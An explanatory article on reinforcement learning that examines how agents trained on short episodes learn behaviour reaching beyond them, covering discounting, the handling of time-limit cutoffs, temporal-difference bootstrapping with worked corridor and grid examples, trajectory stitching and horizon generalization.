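# How agents trained on short episodes come to plan far ahead, and what that says about their goals

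## Episodes, rewards and the different meanings of horizon

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes so that higher scores become more likely. Most of this training happens in short attempts. The program acts for a while, then the training software returns everything to a starting position and begins again. Programs trained this way often learn behaviour that keeps working for longer than the attempts lasted. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated one-legged robot in attempts of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

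This raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how 200-step attempts taught the robot behaviour that lasts five thousand times as long. The second is whether such a robot has, in any useful sense, a goal that lies hours away, or only a good response to each posture.

### The basic terms

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the environment is in some state (for the hopping robot, the positions and speeds of its joints). The agent picks an action (how hard to drive each joint), and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and the rule may involve chance.

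An episode is one bounded stretch of this interaction, after which the environment resets or the attempt ends. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), which describes a widely used library of test tasks, sets out the standard arrangement. The software draws a starting state at random, the interaction runs until the environment reaches a terminal state, and the agent should maximize the expected total reward per episode. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of language-model agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use "episode" to mean one complete attempt at a task, such as resolving a reported software bug.

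The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards weighted less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, and a reward two steps later for 81%. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction has no end. With it, an agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ) instead of an infinite one. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a second reason for discounting, which is that a longer delay makes it less certain that the reward will come. When an episode has a fixed length, the sum is finite anyway and γ can be 1, but Pardo and colleagues note that practitioners commonly keep it lower to favour rewards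 that come soon.

A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a state, or from an action in a state, if it then follows a given policy. Value differs from reward, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts confusing the two first in a list of practical pitfalls. A robot may earn no reward for crouching before a leap, but the crouched state has a high value because of the reward that usually follows.

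In modern systems the policy and the value function are usually neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training computes a loss, which measures how badly the network did, and a gradient, which shows whether increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss. It then changes all the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. For a value network, the loss is the gap between its estimate and a target computed from rewards. For a policy, each step typically makes an action more probable if the return was better than the value function predicted, and less probable if it was worse. The reset at the end of an episode doesn't change the parameters, so what the agent has learned carries over to the next one. This procedure strengthens whatever parameter settings produced high-scoring actions. It doesn't write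 a goal into the network, so what goal, if any, those settings amount to is a separate question.

### How far discounting reaches

Since weights shrink by a constant factor at each step, a reward's weight never reaches zero, but distant rewards soon stop mattering. The usual measure of how far ahead rewards still matter is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) steps. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as proportional to the number of steps it takes a reward to lose half its weight. For γ near 1, that half-life is roughly 0.7 times the effective horizon.

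| γ | Effective horizon | Steps until weight halves | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | about 7 | effectively zero |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | about 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.997 | 333 steps | about 231 | 5% |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count toward the return. A reward exactly at the horizon keeps a bit more than a third of its full weight, and if rewards arrive at a constant rate, a bit more than a third of the whole return comes from beyond the horizon.

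Similar values of γ can give quite different effective horizons. For γ = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, the effective horizons are 33, 50 and 100 steps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) therefore used the effective horizon instead of γ to predict when an agent would switch from one policy to another during training. In the fitted formula, each extra step of effective horizon delayed the switch by about 15 gradient steps.

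The discount factor also helps determine which behaviour counts as best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can go left and receive 10 at once, or go right and receive 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.1 that comes to 4.5, so left is better, because the 50 is too far off to count for much. At γ = 0.5 the right branch is better, because the gain is worth 25 and the loss only 12.5, for a total of 12.5. At γ = 0.9 the gain and the loss nearly cancel, the total is 4.5 again, and left is better. The world and the rewards are the same in all three cases, so changing γ alone changes the problem the agent has to solve.

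### Five things called "horizon"

Researchers use the word "horizon" for several quantities, and an argument about short training and long plans can slide from one to another without anyone noticing. At least five need to stay apart:

- the length of an episode, in steps;
- the stretch of rewards that training adds up for a single update, before a value estimate stands in for the rest;
- the depth of lookahead, meaning how many steps ahead the agent simulates when it chooses an action;
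- the distance that the objective covers, which the discount factor sets;
- how far ahead the agent's own goals lie, if it has any.

A single agent can have a horizon of 1, 3, 100 or 500 steps, depending on what "horizon" means. TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) introduced in *TD-MPC2* to control simulated bodies, learns a model that predicts what follows from an action, and tries out sequences of actions in that model before it moves. On one standard suite of tasks, an episode lasts 500 of the agent's steps. To choose an action, the agent simulates only 3 steps and adds a learned estimate of the reward that comes after. Training updates that estimate using one step's reward plus the estimate for the next state. The discount factor is 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. Hansen and colleagues use a rule of thumb that sets the effective horizon to a fifth of the expected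 episode length, within bounds of 20 and 200 steps.

Designs vary a lot in how much lookahead they do in training and how much while acting. Dreamer, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) applied to over 150 tasks in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, learns a model of its world but uses it to simulate future steps only in training. When Dreamer acts, the model summarizes what the agent has observed so far, and the policy picks an action from that summary without lookahead.

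| Meaning of "horizon" | TD-MPC2, simulated bodies | Dreamer, Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an episode | 500 steps | up to 36,000 steps |
| Rewards summed for one update | 1 | up to 15, mostly from simulated experience |
| Lookahead when acting | 3 steps | none |
| Effective horizon | 100 steps | 333 steps |
| Reach of the agent's own goals | not a setting | not a setting |

In the Minecraft column, the 36,000 steps are 30 minutes of play, so the effective horizon of 333 steps is about 17 seconds. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to obtain a diamond, and a reward that far away has practically no weight at the start of the game. All the Dreamer agents that Hafner and colleagues trained on the game still found diamonds. Rewards along the way presumably explain much of this success, since the route to a diamond runs through a sequence of 12 items. Whatever the full explanation,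 we cannot infer how long a chain of behaviour an agent can complete from its effective horizon.

Episode length, update span, lookahead and discount factor are all settings in the training or control code. The last row has no numbers because designers don't set how far ahead an agent's goals reach, if "goals" is the right word at all. That depends on the network that training produced, and researchers have to determine it by argument or experiment.

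Work on language-model agents has added two more uses. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it takes to complete, whichever system attempts it. They distinguish this from the "time horizon" that researchers use to measure capability, which is how long a task can be, in the time a human would need, for an agent to complete it at a fixed success rate, such as 50%. The first describes what a task demands and the second what an agent can do, but neither measures what the agent aims at.

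### Cutoff and termination

For both agents in the table, episodes can run longer than the effective horizon. The effective horizon can also be longer than the episode. Pardo and colleagues trained an agent to push a cube to a series of targets in 50-step episodes with γ at 0.99, so the effective horizon was twice the episode length. Whether such an objective makes sense depends on how training treats the end of an episode.

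An episode can end in two ways. In a termination, the task itself is over, for example because the robot has fallen or the game is won. In a cutoff, which Gymnasium (the successor to OpenAI Gym) calls "truncation", a time limit ends the attempt although the task could have continued. Some tasks have both. According to *Learning to Locomote* (2020), the standard hopping task terminates when the figure falls and is otherwise cut off after 1,000 steps by default, while HalfCheetah, a related task with a running figure, has only the time limit.

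The difference matters because of what the value function should predict. After a termination there are no more rewards, so the value of whatever follows is zero. After a cutoff there would have been more, and Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, explain that the training algorithm should then put in its own estimate of the final state's value. Updating one value estimate towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping. The two targets are:

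- at a termination: reward
- at a cutoff, or at any ordinary step: reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright, γ is 0.99, and it could stay upright forever. The true value of its state is 100 at every step. At the last step before a 200-step limit, if training treats the limit as a cutoff and its value estimates are accurate, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If training treats the limit as a termination, the target is 1, even though the robot's posture and reward are the same.

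Older versions of OpenAI Gym gave the same "done" signal whether an episode reached a terminal state or was cut off by a time limit. According to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide for Gymnasium users, much code relied on that signal to decide whether to bootstrap. Such code wrongly treats future rewards as zero whenever an episode reaches its time limit.

A time limit can also be a real part of the task, and then it counts as a termination. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem. An agent sits in a safe state where nothing happens. It can jump once for a reward of 1, but it then lands in a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. If the episode truly ends after a fixed number of steps, the best policy is to wait and jump on the last one. An agent can learn this only if it observes how much time is left, because otherwise the last step looks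 like all the others. If the limit only interrupted a task that continues, the agent should never jump.

Towers and colleagues make the same point with a race of a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, a car loses nothing by crossing the line on a course that would wreck it a second later. If the finish is a cutoff, training pushes the car to drive as though the race continued, so it gives up some reward during the race but drives the final stretch more safely. Both cars train on races of the same length, and neither drives past the line in training. Knowing that an agent was "trained on short episodes" therefore doesn't tell us whether its objective stops where the episodes do. This has to be checked separately for language-model agents, because Chen and colleagues count a time-out as a terminal state alongside success and failure, but their definition alone doesn't establish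 how a particular training run handled time-outs.

### Ability and aims

An agent can learn to act well for outcomes beyond any single episode in three main ways. Its value estimates can build on other value estimates, as they do at a cutoff and in temporal-difference learning generally. It can search through a learned model of the world before it acts, as the game-playing program MuZero does. Or it can be a trained network, most notably a language model, that plans during a task even though nobody built a planner into it. For each of these, we can ask how far ahead it works and where errors limit it. All three can produce far-reaching competence, the ability to bring about outcomes beyond the training episode. A far-reaching goal is aimed at an outcome beyond the episode that the agent would give up reward within the episode to get. Competence alone doesn't show that an agent has such a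 goal, so that requires separate evidence.

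## How temporal-difference learning carries value past the end of an episode

Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains a value function one step at a time. After each step, the learner adds the reward it received to its discounted estimate of the new state's value, then moves its estimate of the old state's value towards that sum. Because the sum includes a forecast of later rewards, the learner can use the step without waiting for the episode to end. An agent trained in short episodes can therefore learn to act for a reward that it could not reach from its current state within any single episode.

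### The update and its error

The simplest version, TD(0), changes the estimated value V of the state Sₜ as soon as the agent has moved on to Sₜ₊₁:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α [Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The expression in brackets is the TD error, δₜ. It is positive when the reward and the new state's value add up to more than the old estimate, and negative when they add up to less.

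Monte Carlo learning uses the return that the agent actually collected, so it has to wait for the end of the episode:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α [Gₜ − V(Sₜ)]

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the difference between Monte Carlo and TD learning with a commuter who leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. Twenty minutes into the drive, on leaving the highway, the commuter expects another 15 minutes, but the rest of the drive takes 23 because of a slow truck. Monte Carlo learning must wait until the commuter is home to compare 15 with 23 and correct the estimate. TD learning moves each estimate towards the next one along the route. If the commuter has spent 25 minutes in a traffic jam on another day and expects 25 more, TD learning can raise the original estimate from 30 towards 50 before the drive ends.

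In the chapter's next example, the commuter moves to a new office but still joins the highway at the same place. Monte Carlo learning needs complete drives home to form estimates for the new car park. TD learning can start using the estimates that the commuter built up over years of driving the rest of the route after a single drive from the car park to the highway.

Targets can also use several real rewards before an estimate takes over. The n-step target is

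Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 1 this is the TD(0) target. If n reaches all the way to a termination, no estimate remains and the target is the Monte Carlo return. The two kinds of learning are closely related, because if the estimates stay fixed during an episode, the Monte Carlo error is a discounted sum of TD errors:

Gₜ − V(Sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + …

This holds when the episode terminates, because the value after the last step is then zero. If a time limit cuts the episode off at step T and the learner keeps bootstrapping, the TD errors add up to the Monte Carlo error plus γᵀ⁻ᵗV(S_T), the discounted value of the state in which the episode stopped. This term is the only source of the value that TD learning adds from beyond the end of the episode.

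Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that Monte Carlo returns are unbiased, whereas TD targets inherit any errors in the estimates they use. But TD targets vary less from one attempt to the next, because they depend on fewer chance events, and they allow learning from incomplete episodes.

### Why an estimate can beat the real outcome

In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) gave these methods their general form and the first proofs that they work. He traces the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program.

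A learner can do better with its own guess than with the true result, as Sutton shows with the example of a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to defeat 90% of the time. In one game the player passes through an unfamiliar position, lands in the bad one, and wins anyway. Learning from the outcome would rate the unfamiliar position as a winning one because of one lucky game. TD learning rates it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses.

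This reasoning assumes that the bad position's prospects don't depend on how the player got there. If the bad position always led to victory when the player reached it from the unfamiliar one, the TD estimate would be wrong and the observed outcome would be more accurate. The assumption holds only if the state contains everything that affects what comes next. Time limits can break this condition, because two states that look identical may have different amounts of time left.

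Sutton also tested the idea on a random walk. A marker starts in the middle of five positions and moves left or right with equal probability until it leaves at one end. The learner predicts the probability that it will leave on the right. Sutton generated 100 data sets of ten walks each and trained the learners on each set repeatedly until their predictions settled. Learning from outcomes alone gave the largest errors and TD(0) the smallest. When each learner saw its data only once, a blend of the two did best, because TD(0) passes information back only one step per walk.

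A proof explains the first result. When each state has its own estimate, the update steps are small enough, and the learner goes through the same data repeatedly, TD(0) converges to the values that would be exactly right if the transition frequencies in the data were the true probabilities. In effect, it evaluates a world assembled from single transitions. The proof doesn't deal with time limits, because all of Sutton's sequences ran to a real end. But a transition gives the same information about the world whether it came first or last in its episode, so a learner that treats early and late transitions alike can evaluate routes longer than any episode.

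### A corridor with two-move episodes

In a simple example, an agent moves left or right along a corridor of six cells. Entering cell 6 gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. Stepping left out of cell 1 gives a reward of 2 and also ends the task. Every other move gives no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Each training episode starts in a random cell from 1 to 5, and a time limit cuts it off after two moves. Cell 6 is five moves from cell 1, so no episode that starts in cell 1 can reach the reward of 10.

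To choose between left and right, the agent needs a value for each move. Q-learning, a standard TD method, estimates the value of a move as the reward it brings plus γ times the value of the best move in the next cell. It estimates the last move before a cutoff the same way. In the table, a cell's value is the value of its better move. All estimates start at zero. In each sweep, the agent runs enough two-move episodes to try both moves in every cell, then updates all the estimates using those from the previous sweep. The corridor is deterministic, so the step size can be 1.

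| After sweep | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 6.561 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

In the first sweep, only moves that bring a reward change anything, so cell 5 gets 10 and cell 1 gets 2. In the second, cell 4 becomes worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because moving right from it leads to cell 5. Cell 2 becomes worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because moving left from it leads to cell 1, so the best move there is left for now. The third sweep brings cell 3 to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. In the fourth, moving right from cell 2 becomes worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, which is more than 1.8, so the best move there is now right. In the fifth, moving right from cell 1 becomes worth 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.561, which is more than the 2 for moving left, and further sweeps change nothing.

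The agent in cell 1 now walks right. In a training episode, it reaches only cell 3 and earns nothing, although it could have earned 2 with its first move. Without the time limit, it reaches cell 6 and collects the reward of 10.

However many episodes it trains on, a Monte Carlo learner limited to two-move returns never learns values beyond the second row of the table, which lists the best return available within two moves from each cell. From cell 1, going left earns 2 and going right earns nothing within two moves, so this learner goes left.

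TD learning also fails here if the training code treats the time limit as a termination. Suppose each move comes first in an episode as often as second. Half of the targets for a move without reward then include the next cell's value and half are zero, so the estimate settles at the average, 0.45 times the next cell's value. Cell 4 is worth only 4.5 and cell 3 about 2. Moving right from cell 1 is worth about 0.4, so the agent takes the reward of 2 instead. The agent's experience is the same as before, and only the target for the last move of each episode has changed.

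The number of sweeps depends on how the learner uses its data. With two-step targets, value travels two cells per sweep, and cell 1 reaches 6.561 after three sweeps. If the learner updates from cell 5 back to cell 1, always using the newest estimates, one sweep is enough. Sutton makes the same observation about working backwards through recorded sequences.

How far away the 10 can be before the agent prefers the 2 depends on the discount factor, not on the episode length. With γ at 0.9, the agent would still choose the 10 if it were 16 moves away, eight times the length of an episode. At 17 moves, the 10 would be worth about 1.85 and the agent would take the 2. In the original corridor, the agent would take the 2 for any γ below about 0.67.

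### One line of the target

Pardo and colleagues call the correct treatment of cutoffs partial-episode bootstrapping. It changes only the target for the step at which the time limit ends the episode, from r to r + γV(s′), where s′ is the final state. Methods that use longer targets must likewise add the discounted value of the final state to the sum of rewards up to the limit. The added value is the learner's own forecast, since the environment gives no reward after the cutoff. Whether training on such a forecast amounts to rewarding the agent for later outcomes is a separate question.

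If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to observe how much time remains, which Pardo and colleagues call time-awareness. A time-aware agent can value the same position differently at different times, and its value estimates correctly fall to zero at the end. In their 1,000-step pole-balancing experiment, the time-aware agent's estimates declined as the end approached, while an agent that couldn't observe the remaining time learned one constant value for the whole episode.

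A small grid world shows both treatments at work, together with the mistake they are meant to prevent. One corner pays 50 and the opposite corner pays 20. Each move costs 1, and staying in place is free. Episodes start in random cells and last three steps, and γ is 0.99. Pardo and colleagues trained three Q-learning agents on random actions until their estimates settled:

- The time-aware agent went to the nearest goal if it had enough time, and otherwise stayed where it was.
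- The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always went for the 50, including from cells where the trip took longer than an episode.
- The standard agent, which had no clock and whose training treated the limit as a termination, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time.

The standard agent's behaviour fits neither version of the task. The reason is the same averaging as in the corridor. For cells that aren't next to a goal, a third of the targets leave out the value of the next cell, because the episode happens to end there. Pardo and colleagues give a formula for the resulting estimates, and applying it to a path towards the 50 gives these values:

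| Moves from the 50 | Limit treated as a termination | Partial-episode bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 44.6 |

Stepping onto the 20 from an adjacent cell is worth 19. If the agent is also four moves from the 50, the 20 is the better choice by the values in the middle column, but the 50 is much better by those in the right-hand column. The middle column includes some value from beyond the three-step limit, but too little to change where the agent goes.

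Bootstrapping carries losses back as well as gains. In the Last Moment problem, a jump gives a reward of 1 but leads into a trap that gives −1 at every later step. If the time limit is only a cutoff and γ is 0.9, the endless series of −1s is worth −10, so a jump on the last step has a target of 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8. The agent gives up a reward within the episode to avoid penalties that would fall outside it. It can learn this from episodes in which it jumped early enough to receive some of the penalties.

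### Hoppers, cars and cubes

Pardo and colleagues ran their larger experiments with PPO, a widely used method for training neural-network policies. They repeated each experiment with the same 40 random seeds.

The hopping robot shows how a task that ends differs from one that continues. When a 300-step limit counted as part of the task, the time-aware hopper learned to throw itself forward in the last moments and fall. This "photo finish" gains some distance, and the fall loses no reward because no later steps count, though it would leave the robot on the ground if the simulation continued. Without the clock and with γ at 0.99, the hopper kept pace early in training and then stopped improving. Pardo and colleagues explain that better hoppers reach the time limit more often, so they meet more of the contradictory targets. With γ at 1, the contradictions are larger, and the hopper without a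 clock learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

Knowing the time also lets an agent adjust the risks it takes. In a traffic problem, a car in a queue has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Waiting has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking succeeds 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. The time-aware agent decided when to overtake based on how much time and distance remained, whereas five agents without a clock each learned a fixed pattern that depended only on position.

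The hopper that kept going for a million steps came from the experiments on continuing tasks. In their introduction, Pardo and colleagues say its training episodes lasted 200 steps. In the section on the experiments, they describe 300-step training episodes for both the hopper and a two-legged walker, with evaluations of up to a million steps. If the episodes were 300 steps long, the million-step evaluation was about 3,300 times as long as a training episode. Partial-episode bootstrapping clearly beat the standard treatment for both robots.

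With γ at 0.99, the hopper's effective horizon is 100 steps, which is shorter than its episodes, so no value travelled back from the millionth step. The robot lasts because each hop leaves it in a posture from which it can hop again, and value estimates covering about a hundred steps are enough to teach that. Partial-episode bootstrapping helps by removing false targets near the time limit. The evidence for endurance is Pardo and colleagues' statement that the hopper kept going for at least a million steps. The scores they plot for the two robots are discounted sums, which barely reflect anything after the first several hundred steps.

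The cube-pushing task tests performance beyond the training length more directly. The agent uses a ball to push a cube and receives a reward of 1 only when the cube reaches its target, which then moves to a new random position. The task never terminates. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target, and evaluations lasted 1,000. Pardo and colleagues found that the agent with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets during evaluation than the standard agent.

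The second target usually lay beyond the end of a training episode. At this discount factor, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 60% of its weight, so it still matters to the objective. The agent could learn its value from other episodes, because a cube with a fresh target looks much like the start of a new episode. This is the same mechanism as in the corridor, but with physics and neural networks. However, the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of valuing the next target from the benefit of no longer learning from contradictory training targets.

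Pardo and colleagues found the contradictions especially harmful in methods that store past transitions in a buffer and learn from random samples of them. As an agent improves, it reaches the time limit more or less often, depending on the task, so old transitions misrepresent when episodes end. In a grid world with a 200-step limit, earlier work had found that learning deteriorated quickly as the buffer grew. With bootstrapping at the limit, learning was much faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

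Other researchers confirmed the basic finding with a different algorithm. *Learning to Locomote* tested the same change with TD3, which learns from stored experience, and ran each experiment ten times. Performance improved, most clearly for a four-legged figure and for the running HalfCheetah, both of which often reach the time limit.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true terminations, as standard practice for methods that learn from stored experience. Implementing it still leaves room for mistakes. *rl-triton* (2026), which presents fast software for computing training targets, warns that the value stored next in the buffer after a cutoff belongs to the following episode, so the program has to receive the value of the interrupted state separately. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on training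 legged robots, addresses the problem that a value computed once at the cutoff and then stored stops matching the value network as training continues. The remedy is to store the final observation and recompute its value for each update.

One alternative to bootstrapping is to run the episode longer and observe the missing rewards. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends episodes past their nominal limit until the remaining discounted reward is too small to matter. If rewards are at most 1, γ is 0.99 and the tolerated error is 1, this takes 459 extra steps. Bootstrapping avoids these steps by estimating the missing rewards, so its accuracy depends on the quality of the estimate.

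### What training must have included

Temporal-difference learning can pass back the value of a distant reward only if the agent receives that reward in at least one episode. In the corridor, the value of the 10 reaches cell 1 only because some episodes start in cells 4 and 5, from which the agent can collect it within two moves. If all episodes started in cells 1 to 3, the agent could get as far as cell 5, but the episode would always end before it could step into cell 6. It would never receive the 10, so there would be no value from it to pass back. If the estimates started at zero, moving left, towards the 2, would then have the highest estimated value in every cell from 1 to 4.

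The training data must contain every move along the route, not just a visit to every cell, though the moves can come from different episodes. Suppose episodes start only in cells 1 and 5. Together they visit every cell, and those that start in cell 5 regularly collect the 10. But the agent enters cell 3, from either side, only on its second and last move, so it never moves out of that cell. The estimate for cell 3 therefore stays at zero, cell 2 settles at 1.8, and the agent in cell 1 takes the 2. The learner also has to recognize the state where one episode stops as the state from which another continues. Joining pieces of experience in this way is called stitching, and in worlds too large for a table it depends on how well a network generalizes between similar states.

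*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) builds this condition into a method for judging robot policies from recordings. The only signal is whether the robot completed its task, and many recordings stop at a time limit. The method first assigns values to states in the successful recordings, then passes those values back through the other recordings. The paper illustrates this with two recordings of six states each that timed out. In one, the third state also occurs in a successful recording, so the first three states receive a value based on that success and the last three keep the default for failure. The other shares no state with any success, so all its states keep the default, even though the robot may have been a second away from finishing. Real robot states never repeat exactly, so the method treats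 sufficiently similar states as the same.

An agent that always starts in the same place can explore only nearby states before a short episode ends, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states widely. Gammelli and colleagues note that Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. In practice, agents usually take some random actions, which helps, but in short episodes these rarely lead far from the start.

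*Learning to Locomote* indicates how much starting states matter. It trained simulated figures from nearly identical starting postures and then tested them from more varied ones. At a medium level of variety, a two-legged walker trained this way scored 199, while one trained with matching variety scored 1,793. At the highest level, the four-legged figure scored 1,647, compared with 3,139 when trained with matching variety. HalfCheetah showed no loss. These tests measure how well whole policies generalize, so they can't show how much of the failure came from the value estimates. Most figures also learned more slowly and reached lower scores when they trained from varied starts.

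When these conditions hold, bootstrapping links rewards that the agent received in training, but it doesn't give value to outcomes that training never rewarded. If entering cell 6 brought no reward, the agent could visit it a thousand times and cell 5 would gain no value from it, however much the designers wanted the agent to get there. The estimates must be based on real rewards. Samuel's checkers program moved the evaluation of each position towards that of later positions, but never set the final position's value according to whether the game was won or lost. As Sutton recounts, Samuel saw that a function giving every position the same score would satisfy this rule perfectly. He added a fixed term based on the number of pieces to steer the program away from such useless solutions.

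An estimate that training has never corrected can influence the agent's choices as a reward would. Suppose episodes in the corridor start only in cells 1 to 3, and the initial estimate for cell 5 happens to be 5 instead of 0. The updates pass this estimate back, discounted at each step to 4.5, 4.05, 3.645 and finally about 3.28 for moving right from cell 1. The agent then passes up a real reward of 2 for an estimated 5 that nothing in its experience supports. The false value lasts until some episode includes a move out of cell 5. For this reason, Pardo and colleagues make reliable predictions a condition for their method.

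## Joining short experiences into long routes, and the errors that limit it

In the six-cell corridor, one episode stopped in the same cell where another continued. In larger worlds, experiences rarely meet exactly, and a neural network that estimates values makes a small error at every join. The length of the route a learner can stitch together therefore depends on whether it can join experiences that don't quite meet, and on how fast the errors add up.

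### A start and a goal that never share a trajectory

Researchers mostly study stitching in goal-reaching tasks, where the agent is given a state to reach and earns a reward only when it gets there. The agent often learns offline, from a fixed set of recordings, without acting in the world. Each recorded sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory.

*Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five states and two actions, up and right. Two policies collected the data. Some trajectories lead from state 2 to state 3 and others from state 3 to state 4, but none leads from state 2 to state 4. To get from state 2 to state 4, an agent must combine the two halves. Even an infinite data set would not contain the whole trip, because neither policy ever makes it. TD learning solves the problem as it did in the corridor,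 by passing value back from state 4 through state 3 to state 2.

Outcome-conditioned imitation is a popular alternative to TD learning. It takes a state, the action taken there and a later state from the same recorded trajectory, and trains a network to output that action when given the first state as its position and the later one as its goal. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no value estimates, and it is simpler and more stable than TD learning. But supervised learning guarantees good performance only on inputs from the same distribution as the training examples. Those examples never include the combination "in state 2, heading for state 4", so training doesn't constrain the network's output for it.

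The imitator might still succeed without a guarantee. In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar world with two trajectories. One goes up from the start to a junction and then to the wrong place. The other starts elsewhere and reaches the goal through the same junction. They argue that an imitator asked to reach the goal tends to go right instead of up from the start, because going up led to the wrong place in the data. However, the data contain no other action from the start, so a network might well go up by default.

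Experiments by Ghugare and colleagues give firmer evidence. They first found that existing maze benchmarks meant to test stitching mostly used start and goal pairs that already occurred together in the training data. They then built new data sets in which each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region of the maze, and tested agents on trips between regions. Six of their ten environments were mazes for a moving point or a four-legged robot. The other four used images as input, and one required the agent to collect two keys when each recorded policy had collected only one. Two outcome-conditioned imitators, RvS and Decision Transformer, performed poorly on the unseen combinations in the mazes. Giving Decision Transformer ten times as much data barely helped, and adding layers had no effect.

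Their remedy, temporal data augmentation, gives some training examples new goals. Before training, it groups similar states into clusters. For each example it changes, it finds the cluster containing the original goal, picks another trajectory that passes through that cluster, and makes a later state from that trajectory the new goal. The training data now includes "in state 2, heading for state 4" with the action that leads towards state 3. Success rates rose by a factor of up to 2.5, and RvS improved on five of the six mazes and all four image tasks. The method needs a usable measure of which states are close, and Ghugare and colleagues prove only that applying it once approximates a single join between trajectories.

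Lei and colleagues instead give the imitating policy the highest estimated probability of reaching the goal as an extra input, and the policy picks an action that fits it. This method outperformed earlier imitators, including ones with augmented goals, without using bootstrapping. In their example, going up from the start has a one-half probability of reaching the goal. But no recorded trajectory from the start reaches the goal, so that probability can't be calculated from frequencies in the data. The network that estimates it has to generalize across the junction, which moves the stitching problem from the policy to the estimator.

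### Doubling the distance

Stitching can also come from the structure of distances. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) asked when a policy that has learned to reach nearby goals will also reach distant ones, an ability they call horizon generalization. They rely on planning invariance, which means that the policy picks the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the best route to it. Adding a planner that breaks the trip into stages would then not help, because the policy already takes the same actions it would take with one.

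Let d(s, g) be the smallest number of steps from state s to goal g. A detour through a waypoint w can't be shorter than the best route, so distances obey the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

The two sides of the triangle inequality are equal when w lies on a shortest route. A quasimetric is a distance that obeys this inequality but may differ between the outward and return trips. Some network designs guarantee the inequality for any parameter values. Myers and colleagues prove that a policy can be planning-invariant if it always takes the action that most reduces such a distance.

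The main theorem then follows by repeated doubling. Suppose the policy acts optimally from any start whenever the goal is at most 10 steps away.

1. A goal up to 20 steps away has a waypoint halfway along a shortest route, at most 10 steps from the start.
2. By planning invariance, the policy takes the same action for the goal as for the waypoint. That action is optimal for the waypoint, and since the waypoint is on a shortest route, it is optimal for the goal too.
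3. The policy is therefore optimal up to 20 steps, and the same argument extends this to 40, 80 and so on.

Seven doublings extend the planning horizon from 10 steps to 1,280. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that this property seems trivial in one sense, since the original Q-learning method already has it. They add that the form of the distance estimate can provide it without bootstrapping.

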